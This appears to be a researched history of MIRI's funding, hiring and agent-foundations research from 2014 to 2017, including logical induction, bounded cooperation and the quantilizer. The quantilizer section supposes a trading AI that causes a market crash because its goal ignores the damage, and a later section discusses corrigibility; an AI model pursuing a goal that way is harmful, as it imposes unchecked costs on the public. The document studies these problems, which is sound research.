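ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* collects the main figures from MIRI's public tax returns. The table lists them beside the amounts in MIRI's own posts. It includes contributions but not investment income and other small receipts, which added between $75,000 and $92,000 a year from 2015 to 2017. MIRI had no single budget for 2015 because its plans depended on how much the fundraiser brought in.

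| Year | Contributions, MIRI's figure | Contributions, tax return | Planned spending | Spending, MIRI's figure | Spending, tax return | Net assets at year end, tax return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.24M | $1.24M | – | $0.95M | $0.95M | $2.19M |
| 2015 | $1.58M | $1.58M | – | $1.65M | $1.65M | $2.26M |
| 2016 | $2.29M | $2.28M | $1.83M | $1.73M | $1.76M | $3.10M |
| 2017 | $3.16M by early December | $5.85M | $2.1–2.5M | $1.9M (estimate) | $2.12M | $7.65M |

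An independent accountant reviewed MIRI's books for 2014 and 2015, which is a lighter check than an audit. California law requires an audit once a charity raises more than $2 million in a year, so MIRI had its accounts audited from 2016.

The two sets of figures mostly agree closely, but MIRI raised its figure for 2015 income by a large amount. In January 2016 it put grants and contributions for 2015 at about $1.3 million. Bourgon's review that summer gave $1,584,109, which is within five dollars of the tax return. The change was much larger than the small corrections that Bourgon said MIRI often makes to its donation records. Most of the difference is in donations made outside the two fundraisers, which MIRI first put at $150,000 and later at $467,000. An anonymous gift of $219,000 may account for much of the gap, if the January total left it out. MIRI revised the total for the winter fundraiser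 down, from $351,298 to $328,148.

The other discrepancy affects how far MIRI's 2017 spending fell short of its plan. In April, MIRI expected to spend between $2.1 million and $2.5 million, most likely $2.25 million. In December, MIRI (2017) told donors that the year's budget was roughly $1.9 million, about 16 percent below the central estimate. The tax return gives $2.12 million, which is 6 percent below that estimate and just inside the planned range.

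MIRI made its December estimate before the year had ended, and the estimate may not cover the same spending as the tax return. The tax return covers everything the institute spent, but the 2016 budget left out AI Impacts, a forecasting project that Katja Grace ran with earmarked funds. If the 2017 plan also left out AI Impacts, spending fell short of the plan by somewhere between the two percentages.

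According to MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2016, pay and benefits rose by half that year, from $730,162 to $1,101,325, mainly because people hired during 2015 were on the payroll for the whole year. Other expenses fell from $902,401 to $663,411. Total spending rose by only 7 percent, while contributions rose by 44 percent.

### The cost of one more researcher

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year, which it thought would let the institute hire four to six more full-time researchers. That works out to $375,000 a year per researcher for four hires, or $250,000 for six.

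Very little of this would have gone to the researcher. Soares's salary in 2016 was $70,000 and Yudkowsky's was about $122,000. Part of the grant would have closed the existing gap between MIRI's budget and its income. The rest would have paid for the offices, administrators and workshops that a larger team needs, and perhaps for the higher salaries that MIRI had wanted to offer in 2015.

MIRI's own plans imply a lower cost. In September 2016, it had seven researchers and a budget of about $1.75 million, and hoped to grow eventually to between 13 and 17 researchers on $3–4 million (MIRI 2016). Six more researchers would add $1.25 million to the budget, or about $208,000 each, and ten more would add $2.25 million, or $225,000 each. In December 2017, MIRI planned to hire about ten more research staff over two years while its budget rose from $1.9 million to $3.5 million, or about $160,000 per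 hire.

If a researcher cost about $225,000 a year, the summer 2015 fundraiser could not have paid for a team of ten for long. MIRI already expected to have five researchers by that September, so reaching ten, as it had promised to do at the $500,000 target, meant hiring five more. Those five would have cost about $1.1 million a year, and the entire $632,000 raised would have covered them for less than seven months. MIRI acknowledged in January 2016 that by mid-2017 it would need to take in close to $2 million a year to sustain a team of about ten. The summer's money was enough to start hiring with a year's reserves in hand, but keeping the new researchers depended on donors giving as much again every year. Someone who had read only the July list of targets could easily have missed this.

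### How long the reserves would last

When Open Philanthropy looked into MIRI in 2016, it found that the institute had between $2.4 million and $2.6 million in reserve. At that year's spending of about $1.75 million, $2.5 million would have lasted 17 months. MIRI expected to spend $2–2.2 million in 2017, which would have used up the same money in about 14 months, and it gave donors this figure when it opened its autumn fundraiser. The shorter estimate is more useful because it accounts for the added expense of hiring.

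Soares told Open Philanthropy that he would stop putting additional time into fundraising if MIRI had a yearly budget of $3–4 million and two years' reserves. Those reserves would have come to $6–8 million, about three times the $2.5 million MIRI had. If MIRI had grown to the size it was aiming for, $2.5 million would have lasted between seven and a half and ten months.

MIRI based its fundraising targets on the same calculation. In 2016 it wanted $750,000 to carry out its plans with some caution. With $1 million, it would take more chances on new people and risk its runway falling below a year. With $1.25 million, it could grow faster than Soares expected without that risk.

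By the end of 2017, MIRI's reserves were no longer a pressing problem. Its net assets of $7.65 million were more than three and a half times what it had spent that year, although net assets can include money that donors have restricted to particular uses. By then MIRI had raised its standard for reserves from one year of runway to a year and a half. Its reserves were already much stronger than in the past by early December, when it was in the middle of a fundraiser. It told long-time supporters then that this might be a better year than usual to give to other projects, but added that it knew of none where it thought more money would do more good.

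### Who gave the money

Contributions to MIRI rose by about $347,000 in 2015, or 28 percent. Two new sources more than covered the increase: the anonymous $219,000, which MIRI treated as a one-off, and $166,943 from the Future of Life Institute, which was distributing about $11 million in research grants, most of it from Elon Musk. MIRI's main grant from the institute was $250,000 over three years for the agent foundations agenda. MIRI also administered smaller grants for AI Impacts and for Ramana Kumar, a research associate who was studying self-reference in a theorem-proving program.

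Raising for Effective Giving and its parent, the Effective Altruism Foundation, passed on at least another $137,000. Bourgon thought the group's support was worth closer to $200,000, because some people gave to MIRI directly on its advice.

The new money made up for losses elsewhere. Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, stopped supporting MIRI in 2015. Thiel's foundation is one of ten donors that have given the institute $500,000 or more since 2000, according to MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*. Bourgon mentioned this loss when discussing the fall in giving from earlier donors, but gave no amount or reason. Jed McCaleb also accounted for part of the fall. He had given about $105,000 in 2014, after a much larger gift the year before.

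In 2016 contributions rose by another 44 percent, but two donors gave more than the entire increase. Blake Borgeson, an entrepreneur and computational biologist who later joined MIRI's board, gave $300,000, then the second-largest donation MIRI had received. Open Philanthropy followed with a $500,000 grant in September. Without these two gifts, MIRI would have raised about $1.49 million, about 6 percent less than in 2015.

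MIRI had some warning of this. It combined its summer and winter drives into one that year, from 16 September to 31 October, and said at the outset that a few regular donors were giving less than usual. The drive raised $589,248 from 251 people, about $160,000 short of its lowest target. A reader commenting on the announcement asked about MIRI's record of academic publication. Rob Bensinger answered that MIRI, as an independent nonprofit, could do work that universities and companies had little incentive to do, so it made no sense for it to take on academic pressure to publish. The reader replied that the evidence for the quality of MIRI's research was too weak to justify a turnover of $2 million a year, let alone an appeal for a million more.

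Other donors soon made up the shortfall. MIRI received about $430,000 in December 2016, more than in December 2014 or December 2015, even though it had run winter drives in both those years. Most of the money seems to have come from existing supporters who had waited until the end of the year. The number of donors also rose, from 491 in 2015 to 571 in 2016.

MIRI was proud of its donor retention. It retained 89 percent of its 2015 giving in dollars, compared with a typical 46 percent among American charities, but only 45 percent of its donors, which is ordinary. The donors who left had therefore mostly given small amounts, and MIRI's budget depended on a smaller group who gave more.

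MIRI received larger gifts in 2017. In May an anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum gave $1.01 million, almost twice the McCaleb gift that had been MIRI's largest until at least autumn 2016. Four of MIRI's ten largest donors to date have invested in cryptocurrencies or helped to create them, so its income probably depends partly on cryptocurrency prices. In October Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years, which it intended to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget.

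MIRI (2017) reported that its year-end fundraiser brought in $2,504,625 from 358 donors, twice its highest target of $1.25 million. The total included $300,000 that MIRI expected from a matching challenge run by three outside donors. The fundraiser had about a third more donors than the summer 2015 drive and raised four times as much. The average gift rose from $2,400 to $7,000.

### Why spending lagged behind income

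In the summer of 2015, Soares wrote that MIRI's growth was "limited by how much funding we have available". Over the next two years, MIRI took in about $8.1 million and spent about $3.9 million. In 2017, it received nearly three times as much in contributions as it spent.

This was partly a matter of timing. Open Philanthropy's second grant came in October 2017 and the record fundraiser in December, too late to pay for much that year. Much of the 2016 money also came in the last weeks of the year. MIRI (2016) wrote in its November newsletter that it could take on more research staff and try out a number of candidates, "but only if we feel confident about our funding prospects". It received $430,000 in December, which it could use only in 2017.

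MIRI's rule about reserves also slowed its growth. To hire somebody at $225,000 a year and still have twelve months' runway, it needed $225,000 for the first year and another $225,000 for its reserves. A growing charity that follows this rule should take in more than it spends, so MIRI's surplus of $594,000 in 2016 was in keeping with its plans.

Recruiting was harder to control. When MIRI (2016) announced the first Open Philanthropy grant, it said that the grant and Borgeson's gift would help it double the research team again, as long as other donors kept giving as they had in 2015. But some of the people it wanted could not start immediately. Abram Demski accepted a post in 2016 but first had to finish his doctorate, and Mihály Bárász agreed to join at an unspecified later date. MIRI had also won $75,000 from a Berkeley research centre, mostly to pay for a postdoctoral researcher who would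 work with Stuart Russell and LaVictoire on machines that accept correction. Nobody suitable took the job in time, and the project was cancelled.

MIRI gave a different explanation for 2017. More of its researchers left than it had expected, so new hires added less to the size of the team, and pay was its largest expense.

None of this left much of the planned budget unspent. MIRI underspent by $60,000 to $95,000 in 2016, depending on the source, which is less than half the annual cost of one researcher. In 2017 it underspent by $127,000 according to its tax return and about $350,000 by its own estimate, the equivalent of one or two people at most. The growing surplus came mainly from gifts that MIRI had not budgeted for. It had left large one-time donations out of its forecasts because it thought it unwise to rely on them.

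In December 2017, the money led MIRI to drop its planned limit of 13 to 17 research staff. It was now looking mostly for software engineers, who could work under the direction of others and were easier to find than independent researchers. It also said it would generally pay good applicants whatever salary they needed, as it had hoped to do if the 2015 drive reached $1.5 million. It expected to spend $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019, but it spent $3.66 million and $6.05 million.

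## The mathematicians hired in 2015

MIRI hired four full-time researchers in 2015. It had begun the year with three, Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Soares, but Soares left the research team to become director, so the four hires brought the team to six. Patrick LaVictoire came first, in March. Jessica Taylor started in August and Andrew Critch a month later, and Scott Garrabrant arrived in December. LaVictoire, Critch and Garrabrant had doctorates in mathematics, and Taylor had a master's degree in computer science.

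MIRI's *Final fundraiser day announcing our new team* (2015) also lists Mihály Bárász, a former Google engineer who had earned a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He was lead author on the earlier paper about programs that cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. He would have brought the team to seven, but by December he had put off his start until 2016.

### The four researchers

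LaVictoire earned his doctorate at UC Berkeley and then worked on machine learning and data science at Quixey, a technology company. In 2012, when he could not decide between academia and industry, he went to a workshop at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which had taken over MIRI's courses in reasoning. He chose industry, but the workshop brought him closer to people around MIRI. He then attended MIRI's research workshops and helped write a paper before he joined the staff.

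Taylor had just finished her master's degree at Stanford, where she studied machine learning and probabilistic programming, a way of writing statistical models as computer programs. She had been working with MIRI in her spare time for many months, but her default plan was to do machine-learning research at Google and hope that it would help with safety. She spent much of a CFAR workshop in January 2015 thinking about her career, and decided on MIRI. Before she started, the Future of Life Institute had awarded $227,212 to a project she was to work on with Owain Evans of Oxford. They wanted to write algorithms that could learn people's preferences from their behaviour, even when it is irrational.

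Critch also had a Berkeley doctorate, on uses of algebraic geometry in machine learning, and had worked as an algorithmic stock trader at Jane Street Capital. He had co-founded CFAR, so he probably knew MIRI well when he joined. MIRI valued his ability to explain complex ideas and hoped his enthusiasm would interest other AI researchers in its work.

Garrabrant was a graduate student at UCLA, where he applied theoretical computer science to combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. In the summer of 2015 he had a year of his doctorate left and was choosing between MIRI and a postdoctoral post. He attended a three-week course that CFAR ran for MIRI that summer, then chose MIRI and finished his doctorate in five months.

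Most of these details come from CFAR (2017), which collected such histories to show how it had influenced people's careers. CFAR also asked them what they would have done without it. LaVictoire thought CFAR had raised his chance of working at MIRI from about 30 percent to about 60. Taylor thought she would probably have joined eventually, but gave a 10 to 50 percent chance that she would not have. Garrabrant guessed that he would most likely have joined half a year later. Nobody can check these guesses, and CFAR had a reason to prefer large estimates of its influence. But all four had close ties to CFAR before MIRI hired them, so MIRI was drawing on a small social circle as well as a small academic field.

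Soares told CFAR that a shortage of talent had held back the research team from 2013 to 2016. He thought that if one of the researchers had not joined, MIRI would most likely have had a smaller team rather than a replacement. In the summer of 2015, he had told donors that money was the limit. Both could be true if there were very few good candidates and money limited how many of them MIRI could hire, but his later account suggests that a larger fundraiser would not have quickly produced many more researchers.

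### How MIRI found and tested recruits

MIRI described its recruiting in 2015 as passive. It posted ideas online, waited for interested people to get in touch, and built relationships with the most promising. The study guide and the local MIRIx groups, both started in the previous two years, let newcomers learn the material without moving to Berkeley. Malo Bourgon counted 36 MIRIx events that MIRI sponsored in 2015.

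The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a public website MIRI launched that year, made it easier to see who could do the research. People posted partial results there that were too short or rough for a journal, and others corrected them. MIRI's researchers and collaborators wrote 139 posts in 2015, not counting replies. When Soares announced that he was hiring Garrabrant, he cited the many new results Garrabrant had been posting on the forum as one reason.

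MIRI also ran six workshops in the summer of 2015, up from only one in 2014, to introduce its agenda to more people. At the first, Garrabrant proposed a conjecture about what would follow if a program did something other than what its code makes it do. He thought the lengths of mathematical proofs might help to identify the right answer. Sam Eisenstat, another outside collaborator, disproved the conjecture, and then a revised version of it. MIRI later hired both.

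The three-week course that Garrabrant attended, the MIRI Summer Fellows program, gave the staff much more time to get to know participants. CFAR ran it and MIRI paid for it. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) describes a shorter version held the next year, with fourteen participants ranging from undergraduates to assistant professors. They spent four days on CFAR's techniques, two on MIRI's research agenda and three working together on research problems. In the last three days they practised forecasting, talked individually with MIRI's researchers and planned future work. The program gave newcomers the preparation they had lacked at MIRI's early workshops.

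The 2015 course produced one full-time researcher, Garrabrant, and two part-time ones. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a graduate student in logic at Berkeley, had assumed he would need several more years of education before he could contribute to AI safety. He changed his mind during the course, became a research associate and helped Garrabrant with logical induction.

Paying associates like Benson-Tilsen let MIRI employ people who could not yet leave their universities or did not want to. Some of the unpaid associates had worked closely with the staff and others hardly at all, but MIRI expected those it now paid to spend significant time on its projects. Bourgon named seven people who made significant contributions as associates that year, more people than the full-time team had at any point in 2015. They included Garrabrant, before he joined the staff, and Abram Demski, whom MIRI later offered a full-time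 post. Vanessa Kosoy developed a separate approach to logical uncertainty, and Ramana Kumar worked with Fallenstein on software in which one reasoning system can trust another that reasons the same way. The new arrangement therefore added research not reflected in the count of six, and gave MIRI a cheap way to try people out.

MIRI also had three interns. Kaya Stechly and Rafael Cosman wrote up old results, while Jack Gallagher worked on type theory.

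### What MIRI looked for in a researcher

In the question session of October 2016, Taylor said an ideal MIRI researcher was someone who could think about "thorny philosophical problems and break off parts of them to formalize mathematically". Her example was logical uncertainty. The researchers had started with a vague question about how to reason well when unsure of a mathematical statement. They turned their intuitions into exact requirements, proved that some combinations of requirements were possible and others impossible, and eventually found a method that met many of the requirements at once.

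Taylor also thought this was the main difference between MIRI and most AI research. Other researchers usually wanted to build a practical system that achieved some goal. MIRI's researchers asked how they would achieve the goal in principle if they had, for example, unlimited computing power or an extremely powerful learning system. Someone who mainly enjoyed making programs run well would probably have been frustrated there.

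Soares agreed with her and added that the ideal researcher had an independent view of what it would take to align an AI system, one that survived scrutiny and affected which problems the person chose. He did not want people who just worked on whatever looked interesting. This standard is demanding for a recruit straight from a doctorate, since most graduate students work on problems their supervisors consider worthwhile.

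Another questioner asked whether MIRI had considered hiring a senior mathematician to supervise the others. Soares replied that it had, but that a lack of supervision was not holding the research back. He had not found that senior people were more likely to have the right mathematical intuitions, though he would gladly hire those who did. Bourgon said that MIRI was giving priority in its next hires to people who could write well and quickly.

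An experienced supervisor might have helped with the writing and known which results would interest academics. Soares was judging from a small sample, because very few senior mathematicians had worked on MIRI's problems.

### Critch's theorem about programs that read each other's code

Critch's first major result at MIRI extended the earlier work on the prisoner's dilemma. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) used a version in which each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 points and the other gets nothing, so a player always scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other does.

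In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz studied what happens if the players are computer programs that read each other's code first. One of his programs cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two copies cooperate, and anyone who replaces one of them with a different program does worse. But if a programmer adds a comment to one copy, or rewrites it in another language, the programs no longer match and both defect.

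Bárász, LaVictoire and their co-authors had avoided this weakness with programs that search for proofs about how their opponents will behave. Those programs might have to search through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. Critch limited the search. His program FairBot looks for a proof of at most *k* characters that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't.

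When FairBot plays a copy of itself, the two programs cooperate, provided that *k* is large enough. This is hard to guess, because each program cooperates only after proving that the other will, so it seems that both will search until they reach the limit and then defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them either predicted defection or reached the right answer by a bad argument.

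The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. It concerns formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Löb showed that whenever such a system proves "if *p* has a proof, then *p* is true" for some statement *p*, it also proves *p*. His theorem allows proofs of any length, so it does not apply to a program that stops after *k* characters.

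Critch proved a version that does apply. Write ⊢ for "the system proves" and □ₙ*p* for "*p* has a proof of at most *n* characters". Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about a whole number *k*, and let *f* be a computable function that grows fast enough. Then:

If ⊢ for all *k*, □_f(k) *p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*), then there is a number *K* such that ⊢ for all *k* > *K*, *p*(*k*).

If the system can prove that every statement *p*(*k*) with a short enough proof is true, then it can prove *p*(*k*) itself for every large enough *k*. Critch estimated that with an efficient proof checker, *f* only has to grow faster than the logarithm of *k*, which is roughly the number of digits in *k*.

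To apply this to FairBot, let *p*(*k*) be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy when both have a limit of *k* characters. If this statement has a proof within the limit, each program will find it and cooperate, which makes the statement true. This implication follows from FairBot's code, so the theorem's condition holds with *f*(*k*) = *k*, and the programs cooperate for all large *k*.

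Critch's proof depends on a sentence about itself, meaning roughly "if this sentence has a short proof, then the programs cooperate". Suppose it has a short proof. The system can check that proof and combine the sentence with the fact that it has a short proof to derive that the programs cooperate. This derivation is within FairBot's limit, so FairBot finds it and cooperates. Hence, if the sentence has a short proof, the programs cooperate. That is what the sentence means, so this reasoning is itself a proof of the sentence. The proof hardly gets longer as *k* increases, so for large *k* it counts as short, and the programs do cooperate.

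No opponent can exploit FairBot. If a program is going to defect, there is no valid proof that it will cooperate, so FairBot defects too. Critch also showed that two different programs will cooperate if each cooperates whenever there is a proof that the other will, within a limit that rises with the length of the opponent's code. This holds once the limits are large enough, even if different people wrote the programs in different languages.

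The example raises a difficulty for causal decision theory, which judges an action by its effects and recommends betraying even an exact copy of oneself. If two FairBots in separate rooms print their answers at the same moment, neither answer can affect the other, so the theory recommends defecting for the extra point. Critch replied that a program that would defect could never have met a cooperating FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only if it can prove from the opponent's code that the opponent will cooperate too.

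Critch limited the length of the proofs but not the time spent searching for them. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, so a program that tried them all would soon become too slow to use. The theorem also shows that a large enough *k* exists but does not give a value for it. MIRI had already thought this kind of cooperation was possible, and Bourgon valued the result as confirmation and as a new tool for studying programs with limited resources.

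### Taylor's quantilizer

Taylor's paper was closer to the practical problem of controlling an AI system. It concerned machines whose makers have left something out of the goal. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a program that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. If the program looks for the most profitable action possible, it may well choose an extreme one, because nothing in its goal counts against the damage.

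The "quantilizer" Taylor proposed starts with a probability distribution over ordinary actions, such as the trades a sensible human trader might make. It ranks these actions by how well they are expected to serve the goal, then picks one at random from the top fraction *q* of the distribution rather than looking for the best action. Within that fraction, the actions keep their original relative probabilities.

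Taylor's guarantee covers any cost that is never negative, including one nobody thought to write down. If an action drawn from the ordinary distribution has an expected cost of *C*, the quantilizer's choice has an expected cost of at most *C*/*q*. The quantilizer discards all but a fraction *q* of the probability and scales up what is left so that it adds to 1. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before, so no expected cost can rise by more than that factor.

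Suppose that *q* is 0.1 and that there are 1,000 equally likely trades. One of them would cause a crash that costs the public $1 billion, and the rest are harmless. A trader who picked at random would have an expected cost of $1 million. The quantilizer picks at random from the 100 most profitable trades. If the ruinous trade is among them, its probability rises from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, and the expected cost rises to $10 million. If the ruinous trade were the most profitable of all, a program that always chose the most profitable trade would be certain to choose it, and the expected cost would be $1 billion.

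The designers need a distribution of actions that is already fairly safe, but they do not need to know what the hidden cost is. If ordinary traders often cause crashes, a quantilizer that imitates the best of them may cause more. Choosing a smaller fraction *q* leaves only the more effective actions but weakens the guarantee.

Repeated decisions weaken it much faster. Two choices in a row at *q* = 0.1 can make a particular harmful combination up to 100 times as likely, and six can make it up to a million times as likely. So the method is better suited to a machine that makes one limited decision than to one that acts independently for a long time.

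### Garrabrant's logical induction

Garrabrant worked on logical uncertainty, the problem that the digits of pi illustrate. In late 2015 and early 2016, he and his colleagues found one algorithm that learned to respect logical relations between statements and another that learned frequencies. Bourgon wrote that the two approaches "seemed to preclude each other". Later in 2016, Garrabrant found a single condition that gave both properties.

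*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices on a stock market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who gives a statement a 10 percent chance of being true will buy or sell shares in it for 10 cents. The other three authors were Soares, Taylor and Critch, the former stock trader.

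The market is a list of prices that one program updates every day while another slowly proves theorems. Each day a trader buys or sells a number of shares based on the prices. An efficient trader must compute its strategy for day *n* in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, so it can run for longer on later days, but not without limit.

On any given day, a trader's cash and shares have a value under each assignment of true and false that is consistent, by the basic rules of logic, with the theorems proved so far. The trader exploits the market if, over time, these values have a lower limit but no upper limit, meaning that it stands to gain any amount while risking only a fixed sum. A reasoner is a "logical inductor" if its prices satisfy the logical induction criterion, which is that no efficient trader exploits the market.

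The digits of pi illustrate how this condition achieves what both earlier algorithms did. Suppose shares in ten statements about a distant digit, one for each possible value, sell for 12 cents each. A trader who sells one share in each statement collects $1.20. Exactly one statement is true, so the trader will pay out $1 and keep 20 cents. If the prices were wrong in the same way for digit after digit, the trader's profits would grow without limit. The ten prices must therefore approach a total of $1, even for digits that nobody has calculated.

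Now suppose that the prices do add up to $1, but that "this digit is a 7" sells for 20 cents every time. A trader who sells a share for one digit after another will pay out on only about a tenth of them, gaining about 10 cents a share on average. To avoid this, the market has to lower its price to about 10 cents, unless the digits can be predicted better in some efficient way. Garrabrant and colleagues could use the same kind of argument for any pattern that an efficient program can detect.

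This is a weaker form of an old argument for the ordinary laws of probability. In the 1920s and 1930s Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that if somebody's betting odds break those laws, a bookmaker can make a guaranteed profit from them. But a bookmaker can also do this by knowing one mathematical fact that the other person has not worked out, so only someone who knew every consequence of their beliefs would be safe. Garrabrant and colleagues allowed their reasoner to lose some money, and required only that no efficient strategy could go on winning money from it for ever.

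Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can meet this demand, which had not been obvious, and described how to build one. Their program combines the possible traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day, and looks for prices at which this trader has nothing to gain. One difficulty is that a statement can refer to its own price, as in "this statement is true if and only if its price is below 50 cents". Everyone should buy if the price is below 50 cents and sell if it is 50 cents or more.

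Garrabrant and colleagues got around this by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously with the price. A trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must therefore do neither at some price in between, and the program can choose that price.

The paper lists seventeen properties that people had wanted from a theory of this kind. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their method to have two of them: a program can carry it out, and nobody can exploit it in practice. Ten more followed from the design. For example, the prices settle down in the long run, because a trader could otherwise keep buying low and selling high. The final prices obey the laws of probability and never reach 0 or 100 percent for a statement the axioms leave undecided.

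A logical inductor can also trust its own future judgment. It can believe that if it later becomes confident of a statement, the statement is probably true. This is weaker than the kind of self-trust that would make a formal system inconsistent. The result helped with Vingean reflection, the question of how a machine can trust a more capable successor.

Garrabrant and colleagues called the method "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Its good properties appear only in the long run, which may be extremely long. It wastes computing power and cannot decide which questions are worth thinking about. It also does not become certain of a general rule after seeing every example of it. Earlier theorists had wanted this property, but no program can combine it with some of the others on the list. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version,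 Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues added that it was hard to see how the program arrives at its new beliefs. This is a drawback because MIRI wanted the theory to help make machine reasoning easier to understand.

Soares considered logical induction MIRI's most important result in five years. In 2015 he had named five large open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. He thought Garrabrant had made serious progress on two or perhaps three of them in about a year. The result made him more confident in MIRI's way of working, but in the 2016 question session he said it "isn't that big a result". He saw it as one step towards understanding good reasoning, not as a tool for aligning an actual AI system. Outside reviewers were less sure that it was a step in the right direction.

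### MIRI's scores for its own progress

In its yearly reviews, MIRI compared its progress on each part of the agent foundations agenda with what it had expected. The 2016 review gives the results for both years.

| Research area | 2015, expected | 2015, actual | 2016, expected | 2016, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | Modest | Sizable | Sizable | Sizable |
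| Decision theory | Modest | Modest | Modest | Modest |
| Vingean reflection | Modest | Modest | Limited | Modest to strong |
| Error tolerance | Modest | Limited | Modest | Limited |
| Value specification | Limited | Limited | Modest | Weak to modest |

MIRI rated its own work, and words like "modest" are too vague for anyone else to check the ratings. The differences between the areas are more informative, because MIRI had no obvious reason to overrate one part of its agenda relative to another.

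MIRI did best on logical uncertainty. Its 2015 work on the subject included the two algorithms that led to logical induction, as well as "reflective oracles", a mathematical device that lets idealised agents reason about others as powerful as themselves without running into paradox. Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano developed reflective oracles, and Jan Leike, working with Taylor and Fallenstein, used them to solve an old problem in game theory about how equally complicated players can learn to predict each other. They presented this result at a leading AI conference in 2016.

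The improvement in Vingean reflection was a surprise. MIRI had made no major advance there since late 2012 and had planned to give it less attention in 2016, but logical induction solved several of the outstanding problems. Much of MIRI's best progress in 2016 therefore came from one idea, which began with a researcher who had been on the full-time staff for less than a year.

MIRI fell short on error tolerance in both years. The quantilizer belongs to this area, but the main problem was "corrigibility", or how to design a machine that lets people correct it or switch it off. The researchers fixed some minor defects in their existing models but made no breakthrough. Bourgon suggested that the problem might be harder than MIRI had thought, or that researchers might need a better theory of logical uncertainty before they could state it properly.

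MIRI planned to put more effort into error tolerance and value specification in 2016, and that year it made them the focus of Taylor's new machine-learning agenda. It again made less progress than it expected, which it explained by saying that the work was still at a very early stage and that its researchers had spent much of their time from mid-year writing up new results and research proposals. The larger team had made much more progress on how an ideal agent should reason than on how to keep one under control.

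### Slower hiring in 2016

After doubling in 2015, the research team grew by one person in 2016. Ryan Carey joined in September in a fixed-term junior post to help Taylor with the machine-learning agenda. MIRI acknowledged that this growth was somewhat slower than it had expected. It was still short of its target of ten researchers and had not found a type theorist.

MIRI hired no more full research fellows until April 2017, sixteen months after Garrabrant arrived. MIRI (2017) then announced Sam Eisenstat and Marcello Herreshoff as the start of its first wave of new fellowships since 2015. It was still hiring people it had known for years. Eisenstat had refuted Garrabrant's two conjectures, and Herreshoff had been one of the four people at the first workshop in November 2012.

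## Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI's research, 2016–2017

MIRI's own staff scored the agent foundations agenda. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, which was considering a large grant to MIRI, asked outside experts for their opinions of the work. The experts found most of it unimpressive, and Open Philanthropy doubted that it would do much to make advanced AI safer. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000 that August, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2016), and another $3.75 million in October 2017.

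### How the review worked

MIRI's research did not fit into an established academic field, and few people had the background to judge it. Nick Beckstead, the program officer who led the investigation, therefore asked several kinds of reviewers to look at individual results. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff when choosing the results, because it wanted to know whether one more hire would do valuable work. MIRI sent five results from the previous eighteen months.

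Four of the five concerned logical uncertainty. They were a draft by Vanessa Kosoy about approximating answers that would take too much computation to find exactly, two finished papers by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, and logical induction, which nobody had yet written up. The fifth was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar about how a computer system can reason about systems like itself.

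Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors were Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Christopher Olah of Google Brain and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. Two of them read each paper. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student. It asked these outsiders how new the results were, how long someone else would need to reproduce them and what they added to the theory of reasoning. It asked the advisors whether the work would help with AI safety.

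Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. Beckstead, Dewey, Holden Karnofsky and the advisors then met for a whole day to compare their impressions.

None of the outside academics saw logical induction, because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after an in-person presentation. MIRI would have preferred a slightly different sample of papers. Nate Soares had counted Garrabrant's two papers as a single result and also proposed the game theory paper based on reflective oracles. He gave that paper at least a 40 percent chance of a good rating from outsiders, higher than for any of the four papers they read, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet the other selection criteria.

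### The paper that impressed the reviewers

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) covers the three finished papers. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper received the most favorable reviews. It concerned software that updates itself and checks each new version before installing it. Software that does this by formal proof faces the obstacle to Vingean reflection, because it must rely on the new version's proofs, but a consistent formal system of this kind cannot prove that its own proofs are reliable.

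Fallenstein and Kumar got around this by making each system slightly weaker than the one that checks it. They used HOL, a logic in which computers can check proofs, and measured a system's strength by how many sets of a certain enormous size it assumes exist. A system that assumes *n* + 1 of these sets can prove that whatever follows from assuming *n* of them is true. A program that assumes ten can approve a successor that assumes nine, which can approve one that assumes eight, and so on down to a successor that assumes none.

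The outside reviewer knew of no earlier working version of this idea in a general-purpose logic. They estimated that about twenty people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, though one of them could probably finish it in well under a year. They also noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried their method on an actual self-updating program. Soares agreed in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (2016), and wrote that Kumar was leading the follow-up work but that it was going slowly because HOL itself needed improvement.

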